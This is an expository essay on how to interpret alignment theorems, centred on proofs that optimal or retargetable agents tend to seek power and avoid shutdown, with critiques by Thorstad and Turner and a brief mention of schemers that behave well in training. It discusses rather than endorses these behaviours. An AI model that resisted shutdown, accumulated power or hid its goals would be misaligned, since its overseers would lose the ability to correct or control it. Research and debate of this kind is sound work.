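# Reading alignment theorems: what is possible and what training is likely to produce

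## What a theorem asserts and what a training run does

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of its evidence comes from experiments, but some comes from mathematical proofs about how an agent with certain properties would behave, what no test could detect, or under what conditions a machine would accept correction. Some of these proofs are worrying, such as the theorem that optimal policies (rules of action that earn the highest possible expected reward) tend to seek power. Others are reassuring, such as the proof that a robot unsure of its owner's wishes lets itself be switched off.

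People cite alignment theorems when they argue about what the next AI systems will be like. Those arguments depend on how likely a system is to turn out dangerous if a company trains it in a given way, and few of the theorems address that probability. The rest prove that something can happen, that it happens in the worst case, or that it holds for ideal agents or for "most" members of some collection. A forecast needs further premises about how training works, and people often disagree about those premises.

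### Four functions that fit the same data

A very small system shows the difference. Suppose it receives three bits and returns one, and its developers want it to copy the first bit. They train it on six of the 2³ = 8 possible inputs, all except 110 and 111, and it learns the six answers perfectly. The training data don't determine the other two outputs, so 2² = 4 functions fit all six training examples.

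| Function | Output on 110 | Output on 111 | Weight if all four count equally | Weight under a strongly biased training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit (the wanted function) | 1 | 1 | 25% | 97% |
| Copy it, but return 0 if the other two bits are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 1% |
| Copy it, but return 0 if the second bit is 1 and the third is 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 1% |
| Copy it, but return 0 if the second bit is 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1% |

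*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) generalises this count. It proves that if a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen m of the inputs, then exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, each possible output comes from exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions. In this example, four functions fit, and two of them give the wrong answer on 110.

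Several true statements about this example sound alarming to different degrees. "There is a function that fits all the training data and misbehaves on an unseen case" is an existence result, a theorem that at least one object with some property exists. Three functions in the table fit this description, but one would be enough to make the statement true, even if there were also a million well-behaved functions. "Every function that fits is right on the six training cases" is a "for all" claim. Such claims are the strongest because they hold whichever function training produces, and a single exception refutes them.

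A worst-case result describes the worst member of a set. The last function in the table is wrong on both unseen inputs, so in the worst case a function is correct on six of the eight inputs. Such a bound is useful when an opponent can choose the case, but it doesn't show how common the worst member is.

Finally, a claim about "most" members of a set requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns weight to the members. Under the uniform measure, which weights the four functions equally, the probability of a bad function is 75%. The table shows another measure under which it is 3%.

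A theorem also has an if-clause, the list of assumptions under which it holds. In the example, the number of candidates rises from four to 2⁸ = 256 without the assumption that the system learned all six answers. Real theorems can depend just as heavily on their assumptions. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the task of copying the first bit of a string, which they call FIRST. They show that FIRST is "provably unlearnable for long enough inputs". Yet the transformers they trained on FIRST at moderate lengths learned it reliably. The two findings are compatible because the theorem applies only beyond some length, which may exceed anything met in practice. Summarizing the theorem as "transformers cannot learn to copy a bit"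 leaves out this condition on length.

### One draw from a distribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers fix the architecture (how the parts connect), set the weights at random, and choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the outputs the developers want. An optimiser then changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The random starting weights and the random order of the data both affect the final weights, so training again in the same way produces a different network.

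The training recipe (the architecture, data set, loss, optimiser and random initialisation) determines a probability distribution over trained models. Each training run draws one model from this distribution, which is separate from the distribution of the training data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed such distributions by training small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, runs with the same data and settings fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. Single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, although they were perfectly accurate at the lengths seen in training.

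The same researchers changed the odds by changing the training data. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, randomly reset the last layers of each, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above 25%. A model three times the size needed fewer exam questions for the same effect.

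In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models trained from scratch. They examined ten random starts at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, though at different points in training.

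Behaviour relevant to safety varies too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how harmful a model's answers become after further training on new data. Harmfulness rose in every case, but in the most extreme one, a small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though part of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers. An earlier paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), described the general problem that models with equal scores on data like the training data differ on harder tests, in ways that depend on arbitrary choices such as the seed. The two unseen inputs in the table are a small-scale example of those harder tests.

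All of this evidence comes from small models or partial retraining. Zhao and colleagues point out that many runs at large scale would cost too much. So although the largest systems also have a distribution over trained models, observers see very few draws from it.

Developers filter models one last time when they choose which to release. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between models' answers. The auditors found that some providers had privately tested many variants and published only the best. This kind of selection changes the distribution of released models, and we can compute the change in the example. If developers test the input 110 before release and discard every model that fails, the chance of a bad function falls from 3% to 1 in 98, or about 1%. Under the uniform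 measure, it falls only from 75% to 50%.

Selecting the network that scores best on tested cases helps more on untested cases when performance on the two is more closely correlated. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in their seed, scoring each by how often one can prove that small changes to an input leave its answer unchanged. On handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another. On the Mars Frost data set, however, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so the best seed on the first test set could easily be mediocre on the second.

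### Inductive bias

The 97% in the table is an assumed figure, but training methods do favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Researchers call this tendency inductive bias.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) examined a network similar to the three-bit system but larger, with seven input bits and one output bit. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but when the researchers drew the weights at random, simple functions came up far more often than their numbers would predict. Several ways of drawing the weights gave much the same result.

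This does not hold for every network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that in an extreme setting, the "fully chaotic limit", the bias vanishes and every function becomes equally likely.

A bias towards simplicity also does not guarantee good behaviour. In the table, the function the developers want is the simplest of the four. Had they wanted the second one, with its exception for 111, there would still have been four functions, but the same bias would have given a 99% chance of a bad model. Schemers are systems that behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Much of the dispute over whether most models that train well are schemers is about which of these two cases real training resembles.

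### Three misreadings and their reverse

The simplest misreading is to treat an existence or worst-case result as a claim about likelihood. Someone reads that "a bad function fits the data" and infers that "training will probably produce a bad function". The table shows that this doesn't follow, because the first statement is true in both the 75% and 3% columns.

A different mistake with positive theorems is to take an idealised result as reassurance about real systems. Ebtekar and colleagues, for example, study Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. They prove that a rival can predict better only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data. This is an impressive standard of ideal prediction, but no computer can run the method, as they stress. They also argue that leading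 AI systems roughly approximate it. Any reassurance about those systems depends on that claim, which is empirical and needs its own evidence, including evidence on how rough the approximation is.

Overlooking the measure is harder to notice, because "most" already sounds like a probability. "Most functions" can mean most of the functions in a list or the functions computed by most settings of a model's weights. Kövér and colleagues compare these two measures on one property, whether a function has at least one input on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A Boolean function chosen uniformly at random has such an input with a probability of about 63% when the strings are long. The function computed by a transformer with uniformly random weights has such inputs with probability 1 once the strings are long enough.

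Even the second measure describes random networks before training. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that training does not exactly update such a random draw on the data, and they rely on experiments to show that the bias persists in trained transformers.

It is also a mistake to conclude that a danger is unlikely because an argument fails to show that it is likely. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a well-known post attacking reasoning of the kind described above, includes a disclaimer that its author is not "putting forward a positive argument for alignment being easy". He also reports having become more optimistic, which is consistent with the disclaimer, because a person who raised an estimate on the basis of a bad argument should undo the increase. The estimate then returns to wherever the remaining evidence puts it, which need not be low. In the three-bit example, rejecting the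 uniform measure removes the reason for believing 75%, but leaves both 3% and 99% possible until somebody examines the training method.

### Good weights exist, but training may not find them

Neither the misreadings nor the cure for them is peculiar to alignment. The best-known existence result about neural networks is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and Ken-ichi Funahashi proved independently and others extended. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

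G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where x is the input, the αⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ are weights, and σ is a fixed curve such as one that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0. Then some finite sum G stays within ε of f at every point of the region. A later version identifies exactly which continuous curves σ will do: all except polynomials.

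The theorem is about which weights exist. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, reviews the family of results and concludes that they offer "no efficiency, training, nor generalization guarantees". The results don't establish how many units a network needs, whether the optimiser will find the right weights, or whether a network trained on finite data will do well on new data. Andrew Barron later answered the question of size for one class of functions, but left the other two questions open. He showed that the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√H for H hidden units, so halving the error takes four times as many units.

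The theorem still appears in arguments about the prospects of AI. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that general machine intelligence is impossible, report that their opponents use it to argue that a large enough network can represent intelligent behaviour, since such behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs. They reply that the theorem is "an existence result", which does not establish whether training on finite data will ever find the weights, and that it covers only fixed functions on bounded domains. They are right about this, but their reply only rebuts an argument for machine intelligence. Their own conclusion depends on a separate and much more contestable premise, that the processes behind human intelligence never yield data representative of the future.

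Transformers consistently fail to learn PARITY, the function that computes whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, even though earlier work showed that weights exist with which a transformer can compute it. According to Kövér and colleagues, this happens because, for long strings, those weights occupy a region of zero volume, which a random start will almost surely miss. Transformers do learn MAJORITY, which computes whether ones outnumber zeros. An existence theorem covering both functions would not show that training succeeds on one and fails on the other.

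*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) proves a theorem about this gap for a learner that knows only that networks approximate the target function well. To guarantee an error below ε at every point, any algorithm that learns from samples needs on the order of ε^(−d) of them, where d is the number of input variables. With ten variables and an error of 0.1, that is about ten billion samples, up to a constant factor. This is a worst-case bound, because the guarantee has to cover every function in the class, so it is not a forecast that learning will fail.

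### No free lunch and the uniform measure

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, illustrate the role of the measure. In the best-known version, every learning algorithm has the same accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For yes-or-no questions, that average is 50%. In the table, whatever a learner answers on 110, two of the four fitting functions agree with it and two disagree, so a careful method and a coin toss have the same average accuracy.

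*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out a strange consequence of weighting all functions equally. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is exactly as likely as another blue one. A uniform measure over functions in effect assumes that the past carries no information about the future, so it is less neutral than it may look.

A second theorem with the same name establishes that for every learner there is some task on which that learner does badly while another succeeds. It involves no average or measure, and it doesn't show how often such tasks arise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) sets out both versions and argues that how much either matters in practice depends on which problems actually occur in the world.

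The researchers argue that real data sets compress well, while almost no data drawn uniformly at random does. At most one random string in about 520,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks as images and fed them into networks designed for pictures, which still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Language models, including ones with random weights, gave higher probability to simple sequences. On this view, the theorem is true but averages over problems that hardly ever occur.

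The no-free-lunch theorem is still used as an argument about AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) invokes it against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim "true generality". The objection succeeds against a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but it has little bearing on a machine that is good at the problems people have, because those are nothing like a uniform sample of all conceivable problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes, more carefully, that any claim of general learning assumes some distribution of tasks, stated or not.

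Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to learning the right bias from experience, by noting which assumptions worked on earlier problems. If all sequences of problems have equal weight, past problems give no information about the next one, so some bias has to come from outside the data.

That regress concerns what could justify a bias. Someone forecasting how trained models will behave has the narrower question of which bias a particular training method has. Experimenters can investigate this by running the method many times and recording the results, as Zhao and colleagues did with addition. Extending the answer to a larger model or a new kind of task is another induction and needs its own argument.

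## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have argued that a highly capable AI would tend to seek power whatever its final goal, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet, including its people, into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell suspect that such worries come from projecting human traits onto machines.

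Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), the final version of which appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their proofs assume nothing about human-like instincts. They show that in environments with certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, the rules that assign a number to each state of the environment. How much we can conclude from this about real AI systems depends on how they define "power" and "most".

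### States, policies and visits

The theorem applies to finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of these discounted rewards.

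Engineers usually fix a reward function and look for a good policy. Turner and colleagues fix the environment instead, and study how the optimal policy changes as the reward function varies. They describe each policy by where it takes the agent. The discounted visit distribution of a policy π from a starting state s is a list with one entry per state:

f(π, s) = Σₜ γᵗ · (probability of being in each state at step t).

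If γ = 1/2, an agent that stays in one state forever makes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 discounted visits to it. An agent that alternates between two states makes 4/3 discounted visits to the first and 2/3 to the second. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. The set of all visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), describes everything the agent could do from there. If s is a shutdown state that the agent can never leave, F(s) contains only one visit distribution.

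### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the value of the best policy from state s for a given reward function R. The power of a state is then an average over some distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

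Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward R forever, so V* = R/(1 − γ) and the formula reduces to the average of R, which is 1/2. In a state where the agent can move immediately to the better of two states and stay there, the formula gives the average of the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3. With n such states to choose from, it gives n/(n + 1).

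An action seeks power, in this sense, if it leads to states with more POWER than an alternative action would. This includes much innocent behaviour. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. The definition also assumes perfect play, so a person in a lottery shop has a lot of formal power because some policy picks the winning ticket, even though they have little power in the ordinary sense. For such cases, Turner and colleagues offer a variant that averages over the policies the agent knows how to find.

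POWER depends on the distribution D. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that gives reward only for being shut down, then shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. So the claim that survival brings more power than shutdown can't hold for every D, which is why the theorem includes the word "most".

### Copies, orbits and "most"

The paper's running example is a small environment in which an agent can go left or right. Each side has a room with two states. On the left, the agent can stay forever in one state but must leave the other immediately. On the right, it can stay in either. If the two left-hand states swap names with the two right-hand ones, every option on the left becomes an option on the right, and the right has one more option besides. The right-hand set of options therefore "contains a copy" of the left-hand set. In general, one set contains a copy of another if swapping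 some pairs of states turns the second set into a subset of the first.

For any reward function that makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards between the same pairs of states makes going right strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by rearranging its values among the states. Turner and colleagues say that a comparison holds for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, the members for which it holds strictly are at least as numerous as the members for which the opposite holds strictly. They define the orbit of a distribution over reward functions in the same way. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because ties aren't counted and an even split qualifies. If the larger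 set also has a spare option that is uniquely best for some reward function, the proof also shows that at least one orbit has a real majority. Even then, most members of an orbit may give the right-hand room more POWER than the left, and most may give the left more than shutdown, without most of them doing both.

With these definitions, Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options contain a copy of another state's options, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions over reward functions. Under further conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal. These results hold at every discount rate, but they require symmetries that few environments have exactly.

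A later theorem applies more widely, covering agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, the limiting case γ = 1. If such an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, it tends not to settle in any particular one. It may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the centre of a room without idling there. But an agent that enters shutdown stays there, because nothing leads out of it. In Pac-Man, a player who turns towards the nearest ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of final outcomes. For most reward functions over screens, then, the best policy keeps Pac-Man alive for now.

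The definition of an optimal policy does not imply that it seeks power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment, with the same uniform random rewards, where going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal with a probability of two-thirds, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

### A majority within an orbit is not yet a probability

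The smallest interesting case has three end states: shutdown, A and B. The agent must choose one and stay there permanently. Assigning the values 1, 2 and 3 to these states in every possible order gives an orbit with 3! = 6 members.

| Value of shutdown | Value of A | Value of B | Where an optimal agent settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
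| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

The agent avoids shutdown under four of the six assignments. To conclude that it will do so with probability 4/6, we also have to assume that the six assignments are equally likely. More generally, if a probability distribution gives a reward function and all its relabelled versions the same weight, the option with the orbit majority is at least as likely to be optimal as its rival. Rewards drawn independently from the same distribution meet this condition.

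The probability depends on the measure. Suppose that developers want a system that accepts being switched off, and they train it carefully enough to put 90% of the weight on the first two rows. The probability of avoiding shutdown is then 10%, and the theorem still holds. The error can also go in the other direction. If the system receives reward only for work done while it is running, shutdown always has the lowest value, so all the weight falls on the fourth and sixth rows and the agent always avoids shutdown.

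Turner and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They explain in a footnote that their "most" counts the members of an orbit equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to write a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

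Another reason to doubt equal weights is that an orbit contains every reassignment of the values, including those nobody would write down. If Pac-Man's scores were scrambled among all possible screens, one arrangement of dots could score well and a nearly identical one badly. Most members of the orbit are like this. If training favours simple goals as it favours simple functions, these scrambled goals should get much less weight than they do in the count. We can't tell from the count whether the remaining simple goals would favour or oppose shutdown.

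### Dreamland

If we replace the shutdown state in the table with eight harmless sleeping states, in any of which the agent can stay permanently, there are ten end states. We can assign the values 1 to 10 to them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a sleeping state has the highest value in 80% of those orders. The two-to-one majority against shutdown has become a four-to-one majority for sleep, although a sleeping agent is no more active in the world than one that is switched off. The majority reversed only because the model now divides inactivity into eight states instead of one.

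The philosopher David Thorstad builds an objection on this idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He calls the enlarged region Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either of the two rooms, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

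Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the power-seeking argument with two unattractive choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger could easily be removed by teaching agents about Dreamland, so it would not be much of an existential risk. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this reply. But if a thousand dreams deserve no more weight than one shutdown state, then the number of states is not what matters, and we can infer little about whether an agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

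The objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it abandons the assumption people tacitly add to it, that relabelled reward functions are equally likely. A function that values one dream at 10 and its neighbour at 1 now gets almost no weight. A defender could still plausibly argue that real goals often track differences between outcomes in the waking world, such as who is alive or how many factories exist, and don't track differences between dreams. That is a claim about which goals agents will have, so it needs support from facts about design and training.

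### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad objects more broadly that the argument from power-seeking conflates claims of very different strength. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom first claims that some things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad calls this claim Goal Realization. Bostrom then infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things, a claim Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit. The inference can fail because agents care about more than one thing. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

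This objection has less force against the theorem than against informal versions of the argument. In a Markov decision process, a single reward function includes all of an agent's scruples, and the theorem concerns what is optimal after taking them into account. The bank robbery example does show that the conclusion depends heavily on the distribution of reward functions. In an orbit, Thorstad's own values get no more weight than a rearrangement of them that makes robbery optimal.

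The argument needs an even stronger claim to support fears of human extinction or permanent subjugation. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Agents can seek power without going that far. Most people, for example, want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about staying alive and keeping options open. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents who care about the distant future would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

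Thorstad argues that results about shutdown help explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why a system would try. POWER in the formal sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent may want it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He also draws on the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might itself close off options. Thorstad is right that the theorem falls well short of showing that AI will cause a catastrophe. But a system that resists shutdown in order to save the whales has still taken a decision away from the people responsible for it, and they would have reason to worry about that even if the system had no prospect of taking over the world.

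His last objection concerns the orbits themselves. An agent acts on the values it has. How it would act with those values rearranged doesn't directly bear on its behaviour, and matters only if it could easily have had the rearranged values. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would prefer robbery, but different parents and a different upbringing would not easily have given him those values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 possible orders, only six of which put helping first. The share of orders that put a crime first has risen from a half to three-quarters, but he is hardly more likely to commit one.

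Thorstad concedes that the formal model can't show how easily an agent's values could have been different, because it includes no training or learning of values. He expects that an intelligent agent trained on reasonably good data would come to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, which is also an empirical claim. Part of his evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot. He told it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that GPT-4o can state the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do over months of independent work.

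### Retargetable decision-makers

The first paper covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Trained agents are rarely optimal, and they can observe little of the real world. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument does not require optimality.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" considers any procedure that takes a parameter θ and has some probability of ending in each set of outcomes. The parameter might be a utility function, or the reward function that a developer supplies to a training algorithm. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of θ makes it favour B whenever it had favoured A. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same parameter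 twice, then in every orbit (the set of all rearrangements of a given θ), at least n times as many parameter settings favour B as favour A.

Their first illustration is again Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every order gives six utility functions, four of which lead to survival, as in the table above. One rearrangement swaps death with the cherry and another swaps it with the apple, so the theorem guarantees a majority of at least two to one. For the eight sleeping states and two waking ones, it guarantees at least four to one.

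Many procedures are retargetable without being rational. Examples include picking an outcome at random, taking a number from 1 to 6 as input and choosing death only on a 1, and following any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes, even one that picks the worst. A procedure that chooses death for every value of θ is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish picking a random outcome from taking random actions, which would soon kill Pac-Man. They compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

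Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to learned behaviour using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that is hard for AI systems because it gives rewards so rarely. They imagine rewarding an agent for the items it holds at the end, with a separate value for keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room however these values are rearranged, so it is not retargetable in this sense. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for the key if the key is worth more than the sword, and leave to fetch the sword if the sword is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods generally become more retargetable as they improve. Researchers could test this in simulation by training agents on many rearranged reward functions.

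The new theorem does not require optimality, full observation or a finite environment, although it is not yet clear how to apply it to partly observable environments with infinitely many states. It still relies on orbits, but users can apply background knowledge by considering only the parameter settings they think plausible, as long as the rearranged settings are plausible too. Within that set, each member of an orbit still counts equally.

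In Turner and Tadepalli's framework, each reward function gives a training process its own distribution over trained policies, and the theorem compares those distributions across a whole orbit of reward functions. A developer, however, chooses one reward function, or a few, and draws a model from the corresponding distribution. If that reward function is one of the minority that lead to A, knowing that most reward functions in the orbit do not doesn't help predict the result.

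### Reward and what trained policies pursue

Turner later saw a deeper problem with how his first paper used reward. In that paper, a single reward function is both the signal that trains the agent and the goal that the trained agent pursues. When developers train neural networks with reinforcement learning, reward only helps determine how strongly each update reinforces the behaviour that came before it, a difference Turner summarises as "reward is not the optimization target".

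Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts a cup on a shelf. Training strengthens whatever in the network led to that action. The result could be a habit of moving cups towards shelves, a goal of keeping the table clear, or a goal of making the reward counter go up. Only the last of these is a goal of getting reward, but all three can earn full reward in training. They lead to different behaviour when the shelf is full or the robot can reach the reward counter.

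If Turner is right, counting reward functions gives information about trained agents only when changing the reward changes their goals in a corresponding way. Turner and Tadepalli think changing the reward may have this effect, and compare it to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change that person's priorities. They call this speculation. In a footnote, they say they use "reward function" loosely, and that capable reinforcement-learning methods need not produce policies that are best understood as optimising reward.

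Turner has since become more critical of both papers. He says that the first makes the mistake about reward very strongly and the second less so, and that this mistake led him to misdirect thousands of hours to power-seeking theorems. He added disclaimers to the first paper and now considers it at least passable on this point. He has also changed his view of counting. While developing the retargetability results, he reasoned that the more ways designers could get a goal wrong, the more likely it was that they had. Later, while criticizing arguments that training will produce schemers, he described his two papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He wrote that one cannot count the functions with some property and conclude that training will probably produce one of them.

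He still accepts the mathematics. He is proud of the first paper and thinks it is well written within its scope. He thinks the second might apply to realistic agents and training processes, and that it is the better one for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine-learning researchers. He also thinks its results are informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as one that chooses between plans by how many diamonds each would yield. But he now doubts that ordinary training of language models will accidentally produce such decision-makers. He worries more about people who deliberately turn AI models into autonomous agents and give them large projects.

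### From theorem to forecast

Of the texts discussed here, the 2022 paper comes closest to presenting the result as a forecast. Its conclusion predicts that when reinforcement learning is advanced enough, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world". On the previous page, the paper qualifies the same prediction with "for most settings of the reward function" and warns that it rests on speculation about the goals that training instils. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases in which their results are not concerning or do not apply, such as an AI aligned with human interests or one whose decisions are not retargetable. A reader who reads only the conclusion will miss these qualifications and take "tend to" as a statement about the agents that companies will train.

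*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), a survey of alignment risks, uses the theorem more carefully. It says that optimal policies for "random reward functions" tend to move to states of high power in a wide class of environments. The word "random" implies a measure without specifying which one, and the statement is true if the measure is unchanged by relabelling. The paper uses the theorem to support one step of a longer argument, that many goals give an agent reason to seek power. It argues separately that advanced systems will learn misaligned goals with a broad scope, based on flaws in reward signals and cases in which trained agents pursued the wrong goal in new situations.

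Ngo and colleagues conclude that misaligned systems of human-level generality or above would likely seek power. The theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it covers whole orbits of reward functions, while the conclusion concerns the particular misaligned goals that training would instil. Those goals may lead to power-seeking more often than random ones do, since many real tasks reward acquiring resources, as Ngo and colleagues point out, but they may also do so less often. Justifying "likely" therefore requires evidence about learned goals.

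In *The Veto Variable*, a paper on the human power to override AI systems, Clark (2026) is unusually explicit about the theorems' quantifiers. He says that the first theorem concerns most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, and that the second describes tendencies across orbits rather than facts about any fixed agent. His summary is bolder. He writes that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences", because researchers have proved or measured it wherever they currently can. The rest of the sentence limits this to optimal policies with symmetric reward distributions, to learned goals under further assumptions, and to small simulated worlds. Quoted without those limits, the opening words would greatly overstate what the theorems show. Clark then calls it an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a cost, and mentions Turner's caution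 about reward.

Clark's main argument starts from an agent with one fixed goal that takes time to achieve. If the agent expects human intervention to bring losses and no useful corrections, a higher chance of intervention lowers its chance of success, whatever the goal is. Because the argument doesn't depend on counting goals, it needs no measure over reward functions. But it assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, and Clark grants that people disagree about how common such agents are in practice.

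## Extending the power-seeking result to trained agents

Turner and his co-authors' theorems count reward functions without accounting for training. Training should rule out many of these functions, because it favours agents whose behaviour earns reward. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals consistent with what an agent did in training. They prove that most of these goals still favour avoiding shutdown in a suitably unfamiliar situation, and conclude that a trained agent is likely to avoid it. Going from "most" to "likely" requires an assumption about which of these goals training produces.

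### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar keep the finite Markov decision process of the earlier theorems and divide its states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. They assume the agent learns a goal, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. For simplicity, they treat this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used to train the agent. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's action in each visited state is the best available.

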